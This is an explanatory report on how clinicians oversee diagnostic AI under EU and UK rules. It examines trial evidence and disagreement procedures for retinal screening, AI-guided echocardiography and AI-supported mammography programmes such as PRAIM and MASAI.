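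This change should make little difference to hospitals with high-risk devices once Article 26 applies, because they will then have a separate duty to choose competent and trained overseers. Until August 2028, however, Article 4 is the only one of the four articles that applies to them.

Medical devices stayed within the Act despite industry pressure. According to Taylor Wessing, the European Parliament had proposed moving the MDR and IVDR from Section A to Section B of Annex I. Articles 13, 14 and 26 do not apply directly to Section B products, so any equivalent duties would have had to come from device law. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) expressed disappointment that industrial AI was exempted and medical devices were not.

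The industry did get a smaller concession. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must adopt rules specifying where device law already gives equal or better protection, so that particular requirements of the Act can be limited. The Commission may limit Articles 13 and 14, among others, but not Articles 4 or 26, and overall protection must not fall. The manufacturer's duties could therefore change again before they apply.

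| Article | Who must act | Applies to medical devices from | Can the Commission limit it for them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, AI literacy | Manufacturer and hospital | 2 February 2025, with weaker wording since 27 July 2026 | No |
| 13, instructions for use | Manufacturer | 2 August 2028 | Yes |
| 14, design for human oversight | Manufacturer, which may specify measures for the hospital | 2 August 2028 | Yes |
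| 26, competent overseers | Hospital | 2 August 2028 | No |

### A radiologist rejects the AI's mark

Suppose it is autumn 2028 and the man with the five-week cough has his X-ray at an EU hospital. The AI marks a spot in the upper right lung. The radiologist thinks it is an old scar and wants to leave it out of her report.

The law supports her right to do that. The manufacturer must supply software whose output she can disregard, and the hospital must give her the authority and training to oversee it. If the manufacturer knows that scars reduce the AI's accuracy, it should say so in the instructions.

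A clinician overseeing the device might want ten more minutes to compare an image with an older one. The "necessary support" required by Article 26 of the EU AI Act could be read to include time, but the article sets no minimum and leaves the hospital free to organise its own resources. A hospital could give the clinician full training and then assign too many cases for the clinician to use it.

Article 14 gives her no right to a second opinion either. It requires two competent people to verify a result before anyone acts on it, but only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. For her X-ray, a second reading would depend on the manufacturer's instructions, the hospital's policy or other law.

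These articles also don't require her to record why she rejected the mark. The hospital must keep the system's automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The logs may show what the AI marked, but they would include her reasoning only if the software prompted her to enter it. Six months may also be too short. If the reference standard is two years without a tumour appearing, a hospital that kept the logs for only six months would delete them before anyone knew whether she or the AI was right.

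The patient may never learn that the clinician and the device disagreed. Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to tell people when a system helps to make decisions about them, but this applies only to systems listed in Annex III, not to software that is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

### Britain's proposals for shared responsibility

The UK has no counterpart to the EU's AI Act. It set up a National Commission to advise the government on regulating AI in healthcare, and the MHRA published the commission's non-binding recommendations on 10 September 2026 in *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare*. The MHRA says a cross-government response will follow separately.

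The Commission heard from more than 12,000 people over a year. *Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*, the government's announcement, describes broad public support for AI in healthcare on conditions that include "meaningful human oversight". The Commission's chairs write in the foreword that healthcare professionals' roles may change, but that the public still values them. HTN's *National Commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reported that respondents to an earlier call for evidence had also asked for continuing training in using AI and for better reporting when something goes wrong.

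The Commission proposes to divide responsibility among manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators. Contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers would state which risk controls each side must supply. HTN reports that one purpose of the recommendations is to avoid leaving frontline staff with "the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". The Commission also wants the Department of Health and Social Care to bring together healthcare organisations from England and the devolved authorities, so that patients can get redress for substandard care as AI is adopted.

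A contract could settle some of the questions that the EU law leaves open in the X-ray case, such as who pays for a second reading, how long the hospital keeps records of overrides, and whether the manufacturer must investigate when radiologists repeatedly reject the same kind of mark. The Commission's proposal does not guarantee such terms, and a small hospital may have little power to negotiate them.

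The recommendations on training focus on the organisation. Health departments would develop an "AI readiness toolbox" for particular products. Healthcare providers could use it to assess whether they are ready to deploy a product and what governance they need. This self-assessment could reveal that a training programme is missing, but it is a weaker check than testing whether staff can recognise the product's errors.

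The Commission also recommends that the MHRA guide manufacturers on human factors, the study of how people work with equipment. HSSIB, the UK's health safety investigator, welcomed this in *Our response to the National Commission recommendations on safe adoption of AI*. Such guidance could improve oversight more than extra training would if it led to screens that made doubtful results easier to question.

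### Can a busy clinician supervise the software?

Some doctors think regulators expect too much of the clinician. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., BMJ Future Health, May 2026) describes a specialist who examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and sees what looks like a harmless cyst. An AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. If she accepts the output, the patient may receive unnecessary and harmful care. If she overrides it, she has to document her decision, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy. If the AI then turns out to be right, the delay harms the patient and the specialist may be liable for it.

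So the clinician is legally free to override the software, but in this case she risks liability by doing so. But if the software had called the nodule harmless when she suspected cancer, overriding it would have meant a biopsy, which is easier to defend. Fear of liability probably pushes clinicians towards more testing, whether or not the AI recommends it.

Toro-Tobon and colleagues also object to the workload. Clinicians already work at the limits of their time and attention, and under the rules they are also expected to catch errors in systems whose reasoning they cannot inspect. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that this shifts responsibility for safety from developers to clinicians, who become the final guarantors of the software.

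Review can be worth keeping even though, as they rightly say, it is not a failsafe. The clinician in the earlier example of 100 disagreements missed 20 of the AI's errors but still improved on its answers, because most of her overrides were correct. Where most overrides are wrong, patients would do better without the review, so someone has to measure how often overrides are correct for each device and setting.

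We can also expect some overrides to be right, because clinicians can have information that a model lacks, even if they don't understand how it works. The thyroid specialist can move the probe, feel the neck and ask about earlier scans. If the model is opaque, she will find it harder to work out why it is wrong, but she may still have good evidence that it is wrong about this patient.

Removing the person overseeing the device would also make it harder to notice when the software starts to fail. A hospital cannot suspend a faulty system until it has reason to suspect a fault, and repeated disagreements between the software and clinicians are one of the few early signs. Following up with patients could reveal the same problem, but often only after months or years.

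The MHRA's *Shaping the future of healthcare* (2026) cites a Health Foundation finding that people put safety, strong evidence and human oversight ahead of speed. This public preference is a reason to keep a clinician accountable to the patient, but it isn't evidence that clinicians catch errors.

Together these points justify keeping clinicians in charge of diagnosis, but they do not justify asking manufacturers for less evidence. Hospitals could reduce the pressure that Toro-Tobon and colleagues describe by requiring the thyroid specialist to give a short reason whenever her judgement differed from the AI's output, whether she accepted the output or overrode it. Accepting the output would then no longer save her paperwork. The hospital would also have a record of the disagreement to compare with the patient's eventual diagnosis.

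## Tests run by non-specialists: retinal screening and guided heart ultrasound

The thyroid specialist can question the AI because she can examine the nodule herself. Some diagnostic AI is used in clinics where nobody has the expertise to make such a check. For these clinics, it helps to distinguish *operator skill*, the ability to obtain an image good enough for diagnosis, from *interpretive skill*, the ability to tell from the image what the patient has.

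IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and needs a person only to take the photographs. Caption Guidance guides a person through a heart ultrasound, which a physician then interprets. The FDA authorised IDx-DR in 2018 and Caption Guidance in 2020. In the main trial supporting each authorisation, the operators had no experience with that kind of imaging.

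### From the camera to the referral

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. More than 24,000 people in the United States lose some of their vision to it each year, and fewer than half of people with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye examinations, according to *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018). With IDx-DR, the system tested in the trial, patients can have the examination at their family doctor's office, where they already go.

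The trial used this procedure:

1. A member of the clinic's staff photographs each eye twice, once centred on the optic disc (where the nerve leaves the eye) and once on the macula (the area of sharpest vision).
2. The software sends the four photographs to a server, where one algorithm checks whether they show the right areas clearly enough.
3. If they fail, the operator tries again, up to three attempts in all. If those fail too, she gives eye drops to widen the pupils and has up to three more attempts.
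4. Once the photographs pass, a second algorithm looks for typical damage, such as small haemorrhages and fatty deposits, and combines its findings into one result for the patient.

The doctor receives one of two results, as worded in Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy*. Either the software has detected "more than mild" retinopathy and the patient should see an eye care professional, or the result is negative and the patient should be retested in 12 months. If the photographs never pass the quality check, the software instead returns "insufficient quality".

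The software doesn't use the doctor's opinion. According to the FDA's file on a later version, copied in Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* (2022), the analysis needs only the photographs. The doctor's suspicions therefore can't sway the result, but the software also can't take into account a patient's complaint of blurred vision.

Before the trial, operators had to attest that they had never photographed an eye. They then had a single four-hour course that covered taking photographs, improving poor ones and submitting them, but not recognising the disease. They also had to certify that they had successfully photographed ten people, according to the FDA's decision summary in Innolitics' *IDx-DR* (2018).

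### How accurate the retinal test was

Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 adults with diabetes at 10 primary care practices. None had visual symptoms or an earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. After the clinic's operator had finished, a certified photographer took wider, stereoscopic photographs of each eye and a cross-sectional scan of the macula. Three expert readers at the Wisconsin Fundus Photograph Reading Center graded the photographs by majority vote without knowing the AI's result.

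This reference standard is stronger than a second look at the same four photographs, because the experts saw more than twice as much of the retina as the AI did. Of the 892 people who completed the procedures, 40 had no complete expert grading and 33 had no result from IDx-DR. The other 819 divide as follows:

| | Experts found more than mild retinopathy | Experts did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
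| IDx-DR positive | 173 | 65 | 238 |
| IDx-DR negative | 25 | 556 | 581 |
| Total | 198 | 621 | 819 |

IDx-DR detected 87.4% of the people with the disease (its *sensitivity*) and correctly gave a negative result to 89.5% of those without it (its *specificity*). The trial's main figures, which are statistically adjusted, are 87.2% and 90.7%. IDx-DR missed one of the 38 people whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease.

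The sensitivity result is less certain than the abstract suggests. Abràmoff and colleagues report that the system exceeded an endpoint of 85%, but the 95% confidence interval (81.8% to 91.2%) extends below that endpoint. The trial's null hypothesis was a sensitivity below 75%.

More than a quarter of the positive results were wrong (65 of 238). Partway through the trial, the researchers sought out patients with poorly controlled blood sugar to find more cases. Of these patients, 101 of 319 had the disease, compared with 97 of the other 500. The share of wrong positives would probably be a little higher in an ordinary clinic, because false alarms make up more of the positive results when fewer patients have the disease.

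IDx-DR gave a usable result for 96.1% of people with a complete expert grading, but achieving this required giving almost a quarter of participants the eye drops. When the manufacturer later re-analysed the trial's images, the first photographs, taken without drops, were good enough for only 63% of patients. A clinic that did not give the drops would get usable results for a much smaller share of patients than the trial did.

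People who get no result may also have retinopathy. Of the 33 whose photographs never passed, ten had more than a mild case. Clouding of the lens, as in a cataract, made good photographs harder to get, so the test is more likely to fail in patients who already have another eye problem.

The manufacturer, IDx, paid for the trial. To limit the company's influence, an outside contractor locked the software beforehand and withheld the results from IDx until the data were final.

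### When the family doctor doubts the result

Suppose a woman has had poorly controlled diabetes for 12 years and her IDx-DR result is negative. Her doctor doubts the result, but nobody at the clinic can read a retinal photograph.

The doctor could repeat the test, but the second result would probably be the same, even if the first was wrong. In a separate study described in the FDA's summary, operators carried out the whole procedure ten times on each of 24 people, and 23 of those people got the same result every time their photographs were usable. This is reassuring about the operators' consistency.

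The doctor could look into the eye with an ophthalmoscope, but this is a weak check even when an expert does it. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists using one detected 33%, 34% and 73% of cases. If the doctor saw nothing wrong, she would have little reason to feel reassured.

Her best option is to refer the patient anyway. She can justify this override from the patient's history, without interpreting the photographs. An unnecessary referral means the patient visits an eye specialist, which people with diabetes should do regularly in any case.

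Overriding a positive result is much harder to defend. The doctor has no retinal evidence of their own to contradict the AI, and the warnings in Digital Diagnostics' *Indications for Use* tell users to refer such patients immediately. The warnings state that the test misses some disease and gives some false positives, but they include no procedure for disputing a result, so in practice the referral settles any dispute.

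Digital Diagnostics, the current manufacturer, excludes from the test anyone who reports blurred vision, floaters or vision loss that glasses cannot correct. It also excludes pregnant patients, people with certain earlier diagnoses such as macular oedema (swelling at the centre of the retina), and anyone who has had retinal surgery, laser treatment or injections into the eye. A patient who later develops symptoms such as floaters should go straight to an eye care provider, and a negative result is no reason to delay the referral.

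The doctor needs to know these limits more than she needs to know how to recognise a haemorrhage. She also has to explain that the test covers only one disease. In the trial, the experts noted an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, in 11 people, and IDx-DR returned a negative result for six of them. The test was not designed to find glaucoma, but a specialist looking at the same photographs might have noticed the enlarged cup.

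According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a review of AI in eye medicine, the manufacturer has taken on some of the legal risk through contracts that make it liable instead of the clinician. The review calls this exceptional. The arrangement partly answers the complaint by Toro-Tobon and colleagues that clinicians have to guarantee software they cannot inspect. The contracts would presumably not protect a doctor who tested a patient with symptoms and then ignored the symptoms.

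### A nurse's scan and a cardiologist's reading

In an echocardiogram, or heart ultrasound, the operator tilts and rotates a probe on the chest until the screen shows a standard view of the heart. Narang, Bae and colleagues (2021), in *Utility of a Deep-Learning Algorithm to Guide Novices to Acquire Echocardiograms*, tested whether Caption Guidance could help eight nurses with no ultrasound experience do this.

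The software estimates from the live image how far the probe is from the ideal position. A meter on the screen rises as the nurse gets closer, and the screen shows instructions, such as to rotate the probe slowly counter-clockwise. If she keeps the meter above a threshold for at least two seconds, the software records a clip. If she hasn't managed this after two minutes, she can choose to save her best attempt. The software uses only the live image, and Narang and colleagues state that the algorithm needs no input from the clinician.

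The nurses trained for two days, with five to six hours of teaching and practice, according to the FDA's decision summary in Innolitics' *Caption Guidance* (2020). At the end, they were evaluated on their scanning skills and the quality of their images. Each nurse then scanned 30 patients, recording ten standard views of each heart. A trained sonographer scanned the same patients on the same type of machine without the software's guidance.

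Five cardiologists independently judged whether each nurse's examination was good enough to assess particular features of the heart. The first four features in the table were the trial's main endpoints, each with a target of 80%.

| Feature | Nurses' examinations good enough to assess it |
|---|---|
| Size of the left ventricle | 98.8% |
| Function of the left ventricle | 98.8% |
| Fluid around the heart | 98.8% |
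| Size of the right ventricle | 92.5% |
| Tricuspid valve | 83.3% |
| Size of the inferior vena cava, a large vein | 57.5% |

These percentages measure how often a cardiologist could reach a judgement, not how often the judgement was right. The evidence on that is how often cardiologists' conclusions from the nurses' scans matched those from the sonographers' scans. For the four main features, they agreed in 92.5% to 99.6% of patients whose scans both allowed a judgement.

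Agreement about fluid around the heart is easy to achieve because only 8 of the 244 enrolled patients had a significant amount, so a cardiologist who always reported none would have been right about 97% of the time. The results for the ventricles are more informative because 177 patients had a left ventricle of abnormal size or function.

The nurses did not match the sonographers on every measure. A separate program for measuring heart function could produce an estimate from 85.1% of the sonographers' examinations but only 65.5% of the nurses'. The nurses' results also varied with patients' body size. Their scans were good enough to assess the right ventricle in all patients with a body mass index below 25, but in only 84.8% of those with an index of 30 or above.

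The trial had no group of nurses who received the same training but scanned without the AI, so its results cannot separate the effect of the software from that of the training. The design was arguably enough for authorisation, because the FDA had to decide whether nurses could use the product safely as sold. A hospital choosing between the software and more teaching would need a comparison with nurses who had the training alone.

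### Studies since authorisation

Other companies now make similar retinal tests. FDA's *Total Product Life Cycle* database lists AEYE Health and Eyenuk alongside Digital Diagnostics. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the maker of IDx-DR reports that more than 1,000 clinics have the system. That figure doesn't measure the quality of the photographs or how many patients go to their referral appointments.

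Much of the newer research tests devices under trial conditions. In *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), several of whom work for AEYE Health, report three studies of the company's test. The studies included more than 1,200 patients in total and again used experts at a reading centre for comparison. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a trial of LumineticsGo at eight primary care sites. LumineticsGo is a successor to LumineticsCore that uses a handheld camera and needs only one photograph per eye, which makes the operator's job easier but gives the AI less of the retina to examine.

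*Artificial Intelligence Empowers Novice Users to Acquire Diagnostic-Quality Echocardiography* (Trost, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which nurses without ultrasound experience recorded ten views of the heart with AI guidance at two medical centres. *Limited echocardiogram acquisition by novice clinicians aided with deep learning* (Kumar, Baum and colleagues, 2025) describes a single-centre randomised trial of whether such software improves scans by clinicians with no cardiac ultrasound training. Randomisation makes it possible to separate the software's effect from that of the operators' ability.

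*Artificial intelligence guided nonexpert echocardiogram* comes closer to heavy everyday use, since its ten examiners made 887 scans of 789 people. But the people scanned were healthy young adults, whereas about nine in ten patients in the nurse trial had a heart abnormality.

Trials like these cannot show how operator skill changes over time. A clinic's trained photographer may leave and hand the job to a colleague who never took the course, or a nurse may scan two patients a month instead of the 30 scanned in one study. The software would probably reject many of the resulting bad images, so a clinic could easily check on operators by watching for a fall in the share of usable results, but this would not reveal wrong diagnoses.

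### Who could notice a mistake

| | IDx-DR | Caption Guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes the image | Clinic staff, after four hours of training in the trial | A nurse, after five to six hours of training in the trial |
| Who judges its quality | The software | The software, then the physician |
| Who interprets it | The software | A qualified medical professional |
| Does the AI receive a clinician's opinion? | No | No |
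| What happens in a disagreement | The doctor can refer the patient despite a negative result | The nurse can record a view again; the physician can reject the images |

A nurse using Caption Guidance can disagree with its instructions for positioning the probe, but she has little expertise to judge them by. Disagreement matters more later, when a physician finds that a recording the software accepted is not good enough. In the nurse trial, the cardiologists judged 6.2% of the automatically recorded clips to be below diagnostic quality. The warnings require a qualified professional to check that the images are adequate and anatomically correct, so someone with interpretive skill examines every scan.

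The physician still cannot see what the nurse failed to record. A poor scan of the inferior vena cava is fairly safe because the physician knows she cannot assess the vein. A clear clip from slightly the wrong angle is more dangerous because she may not notice the error. The trial could detect such errors because a sonographer had scanned the same patient, but in ordinary practice there is usually no second scan.

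With IDx-DR, the eye specialist is the first person who can notice an interpretive error, and specialists see mainly patients with positive results. If the 819 people in the trial had been ordinary patients, specialists would have received 238 referrals, including 65 false alarms. The 25 people whose disease the test missed would have been told to return in a year. The test would have seemed overcautious to the specialists, who could not have counted its misses.

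Even their count of false alarms would be unreliable. When an ophthalmologist examines a referred patient and finds nothing, the AI may still be right, given the low detection rates that Abràmoff and colleagues cite. A fair check would require photographs and expert grading similar to those in the trial.

The FDA accepted the risk of missed cases partly because retinopathy progresses slowly and later tests give further chances to find it. This reasoning depends on patients returning, but many people with diabetes already skip their eye examinations, and a negative result could make the next one seem less urgent. Still, patients who would otherwise have had no examination are better off with a test that finds 87% of cases, and offering it at the family doctor's office makes it easier to repeat.

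Clinics could find some of the missed cases by sending a random sample of negative photographs to expert readers. This would also provide evidence about wrong negative results, which referrals cannot provide.

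## Breast screening: fixed rules for when radiologist and AI disagree

Expert checks of negative results are standard practice in European breast screening, whereas a retinal clinic would have to arrange them specially. Two radiologists read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breasts), because a single reader misses more cancers. The two radiologists sometimes disagree, so screening programmes already had procedures for resolving disagreements when AI arrived, and any new software has to fit into them.

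### How two radiologists settle a disagreement

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes the German procedure. Two radiologists independently read four images, two of each breast. If either finds something suspicious, the examination goes to a consensus conference, which includes both readers and a head radiologist. If the conference still considers the finding suspicious, the programme *recalls* the woman for further tests, such as ultrasound. A single radiologist therefore can't recall a woman, or clear her if the other reader has found something suspicious.

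British readers also work independently, according to AuntMinnie's *Can AI be a second reader in breast cancer screening?*. In the Swedish region of Skåne, the second reader can see the first reader's decision, and readers choose which difficult cases to refer to a consensus meeting of two radiologists. Knowing a colleague's decision may influence a reader, much as an AI output may influence a concurrent reader.

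Double reading takes a lot of work for a modest gain. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, cite a meta-analysis which found that a second reading detects 0.44 extra cancers per 1,000 women, or about one per 2,300. Many countries are also short of breast radiologists.

AI could change any step of this procedure. In Germany's PRAIM study, it prompted radiologists to reconsider examinations they had judged normal. In Sweden's MASAI trial, it determined whether one or two radiologists read the images. In ScreenTrustCAD, also Swedish, it could send an examination to the consensus meeting.

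### PRAIM: a second look at a normal verdict

PRAIM covered 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The software came from Vara, a Berlin company that employs some of the paper's authors. Its safety net worked like this:

1. The AI analyses the images and any earlier ones. It tags clearly unsuspicious examinations "normal" in the radiologist's worklist and selects about 1.5% as highly suspicious, without showing which.
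2. The radiologist reads the images with no AI marks on them and enters a verdict.
3. If she enters "suspicious", no alert appears. If she enters "normal" for one of the highly suspicious examinations, an alert appears and the software highlights the region concerned.
4. She either keeps her verdict or changes it to suspicious.
5. A suspicious verdict from either reader leads to the usual consensus conference.

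The software compares the radiologist's verdict with its own result to determine whether the alert appears, but the verdict does not affect the AI's score. The AI acts as a second reader for the alert, although the radiologist's first verdict isn't wholly unaided. A radiologist who opens an examination without a "normal" tag already knows that the AI did not classify it as clearly unsuspicious.

At least one of the two radiologists used the AI software for 260,739 women. The safety net had these results:

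| Stage | Examinations | Share of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| AI rated the examination highly suspicious | 3,959 | 1.5% of all examinations |
| Alert appeared after a "normal" verdict | 2,233 | 56% |
| Radiologist changed the verdict | 1,077 | 48% |
| Programme recalled the woman | 541 | 50% |
| Tests found cancer | 204 | 38% |

Radiologists dismissed slightly more than half of the alerts (1,156 of 2,233), so they did not automatically follow the software. They spent a median of 99 seconds on examinations with alerts, compared with 16 seconds on those tagged normal. Only half of the verdicts they changed after an alert led to a recall, but 38% of the women recalled this way had cancer, compared with 14.5% of all recalled women in the AI group.

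Eisemann and colleagues write that the 204 cancers "would have been missed otherwise". That may be too strong, because the other radiologist could have flagged some of the same examinations. Also, 61 of the 204 were *in situ* cancers, which have not spread beyond where they began, and some of these would never have harmed the women who had them.

The dismissed alerts leave a larger gap in the evidence. Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the radiologists were right to dismiss them, and plan to investigate after two to three years of follow-up.

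Sending every dismissed alert to the consensus conference could have filled some of this gap sooner. It would have added at most 1,156 cases to the conferences' 32,341, an increase of less than 4%. Under the actual rule, the radiologist who had called the examination normal could dismiss the alert alone.

In the AI group, radiologists also raised concerns about 8,032 examinations that the AI had tagged "normal", and these went to a conference. Some of these radiologists may have been using other software and not seen the tag. The conferences led to 1,905 recalls, which found 20 cancers that would otherwise have been overlooked. About 99% of the recalls found no cancer.

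Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if no radiologist had read the examinations tagged normal. The AI group would still have had 16.7% more cancers detected and 15% fewer recalls than the control group. However, the AI would have acted as an autonomous device for more than half of all women.

### Why the choice of software could bias PRAIM

In PRAIM, radiologists chose for each examination whether to use Vara's viewer or their usual one, so the study was not randomised. An examination counted towards the control group if neither reader used Vara's viewer to submit a report.

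During the study, Eisemann and colleagues learned that some radiologists read the examinations tagged "normal" in Vara's viewer, which could present them one after another, and then switched to their usual software for the rest. They switched because Vara's viewer could not enlarge all four images together for much of the study, and because a consensus conference was easier if everyone had marked the images in the same program. This left the control group with a larger share of the women who were likely to have cancer, which would make AI-supported reading appear to find fewer cancers than it did.

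The researchers corrected for this with *overlap weighting*. They first estimated the probability *p* that a given pair of radiologists would use the AI viewer for an examination with a given tag. An examination read with AI then gets the weight 1 − *p*, and one read without it gets the weight *p*. Suppose that a pair reads 200 examinations, half of them tagged normal:

| | Read with AI | Read without AI | Weighted total with AI | Weighted total without AI |
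|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged normal (*p* = 0.9) | 90 | 10 | 90 × 0.1 = 9 | 10 × 0.9 = 9 |
| Not tagged (*p* = 0.3) | 30 | 70 | 30 × 0.7 = 21 | 70 × 0.3 = 21 |

Before weighting, three-quarters of the AI examinations have the tag, compared with one in eight of the others. After weighting, the share with the tag is the same in both groups. Pairs who always or never used the AI viewer don't affect the result, because none of their examinations has a counterpart in the other group.

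With these weights, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The unweighted rates were 6.4 and 6.0. The weighting affected recalls even more. The unweighted recall rates were 44.5 per 1,000 with AI and 38.4 without, and the weighted rates were 37.4 and 38.3. Radiologists who recall many women probably used the AI viewer more than their colleagues did.

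The claim that AI did not increase recalls therefore depends on the adjustment. Eisemann and colleagues tested the adjustment in several ways. For example, they also adjusted for age and breast density, which left the increase in detection at 17.6%. They also compared groups that should not have differed and found a difference of 0.8%, but the interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so some bias may remain.

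Weighting can't correct for what radiologists had already seen. A radiologist who worked through the list of examinations tagged normal and then switched viewers knew that the remaining examinations lacked the tag. The AI therefore influenced some of the control readings, which could have made those readers more alert to cancer, or quicker to suspect it where there was none.

### MASAI: a score that sets the number of readers

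The MASAI trial avoided the problem of choice by randomising women. In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report on 53,043 women in the AI group and 52,872 in a control group with ordinary double reading.

Software called Transpara gave each examination in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start but were told to finish reading before turning on the marks showing where the AI had found something. In the report's terms, the AI was a concurrent reader for the score and a second reader for the marks. The AI did not receive the radiologists' decisions as input.

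The trial deliberately used the score's influence on radiologists. Lång and colleagues reasoned that a low score would make radiologists less likely to recall healthy women and a high score would make them less likely to overlook a cancer. PRAIM's designers, by contrast, had tried to limit automation bias by holding back the alert.

Radiologists were instructed to recall the riskiest 1% or so of women unless the finding was an obvious false positive, but they recalled only 38.9% of them. Lång and colleagues give more detail for the first 80,000 participants. The AI put 490 of those women in this category. The radiologists recalled 189, of whom 136 had cancer, and cleared the other 301.

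Recalling all 490 would have increased the AI group's recalls by about a third, from 861 to 1,162. Hernström and colleagues conclude that radiologists need the final say to limit false alarms. But wrongly clearing a woman with cancer also lowers the recall rate, so these figures don't show how many overrides were right.

Radiologists could also recall women whom the AI rated as low or intermediate risk. In the first part of the trial, they recalled 440 women with scores of 1 to 9, 114 of them because of symptoms the women had reported, such as a lump. The AI analysed only images, so it could not have taken these reports into account.

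The main results from screening were:

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Consensus meetings | 2,023 | 1,958 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists using the AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. After the first 80,000 women, the increase in cancers found had been 20%. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have learned to work with the AI and trust it more, though chance could also explain some of the difference. Lång and colleagues had warned that growing trust could turn into over-reliance.

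### Cancers that appeared between screening rounds

A programme with a higher detection rate could be finding dangerous cancers earlier, or finding more cancers that would never have caused harm. MASAI's primary outcome was therefore the rate of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening but before the woman's next round, or within two years if that screening was her last.

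*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Before the trial, the researchers decided to accept the AI procedure if it led to at most 20% more interval cancers. The upper limit of the confidence interval is an 18% increase, so the procedure met this criterion.

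Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* reported this as a 12% reduction in interval cancers. That is the best estimate, but the confidence interval includes an increase, so the trial supports the conclusion that screening with AI is not much worse than double reading and possibly better.

With interval cancers counted as misses, sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The higher sensitivity comes mostly from extra cancers found at screening. The AI group had 76 more of these, but only about 11 fewer interval cancers (roughly 82 compared with 93). If all the extra cancers would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, interval cancers should have fallen much further. Some would presumably have been found at the next screening, and others perhaps never. Both differences are uncertain, but a programme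 shouldn't assume that all 76 cancers would otherwise have been diagnosed harmfully late.

The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89) and fewer larger than two centimetres (38 compared with 48). These differences are encouraging, but Gommers and colleagues present them as descriptive.

### ScreenTrustCAD: the AI as an independent reader

In ScreenTrustCAD, a study of about 55,000 women, two radiologists read each examination without knowing the AI's result. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that an examination went to the consensus discussion if the AI's score was above a set threshold, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. The radiologists at the discussion could see the AI's findings, and they decided whether to recall the woman.

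Every examination had three separate readings, so the researchers could compare different combinations of readings for the same women. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, reports that the AI with one radiologist found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did (95% confidence interval 0% to 9%). Eisemann and colleagues report that this combination also led to 4% fewer recalls. When the AI was the only initial reader, it found 2% fewer cancers, with an interval from 7% fewer to 4% more.

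An AI that flags different women from the radiologist is more useful as a safeguard, but it can also create more work for the people who settle disagreements. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* tested the effect on workload using Norwegian records. With two radiologists, 8.8% of examinations went to consensus. If the AI had replaced one of them and flagged as many examinations as an average radiologist (5.8%), 10.4% would have gone to consensus. Assuming that each reader flags 5.8% and that every examination flagged by either reader goes to consensus, two radiologists would both have flagged about 2.8% of examinations, compared with only about 1.2% for the AI and a radiologist.

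### Who can veto whom

| | PRAIM | MASAI | ScreenTrustCAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can dismiss a high AI score? | The radiologist who receives the alert | The radiologists reading the examination | The consensus discussion |
| Can a low AI score stop a radiologist from raising a suspicion? | No | No | No |
| Can the AI recall a woman alone? | No | No | No |
| Does the AI software receive the radiologist's verdict? | Yes, to decide whether to show an alert | No | No |
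| Who were the readers? | 119 radiologists, with no exclusions for lack of experience | 16 breast radiologists, 14 with more than five years' experience | Two radiologists per woman, unaware of the AI result |

The AI influences the procedure most in ScreenTrustCAD, where one radiologist cannot dismiss its result. Its influence is less visible in MASAI, where a low score means that only one radiologist reads the mammogram. The score does not overrule that radiologist, but a second one might have disagreed.

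That makes the remaining reader's expertise more important. In MASAI, only radiologists with more than two years' experience in breast imaging could read alone. Lång and colleagues expect this requirement to need revising and caution that their results may not apply to programmes with less experienced readers. PRAIM's radiologists were all trained to interpret the tags and alerts, but the training covered the product's functions and did not test whether they could recognise its errors. Vara also updated the AI models three times during the study, so what radiologists had learned about the models' typical mistakes could have become outdated.

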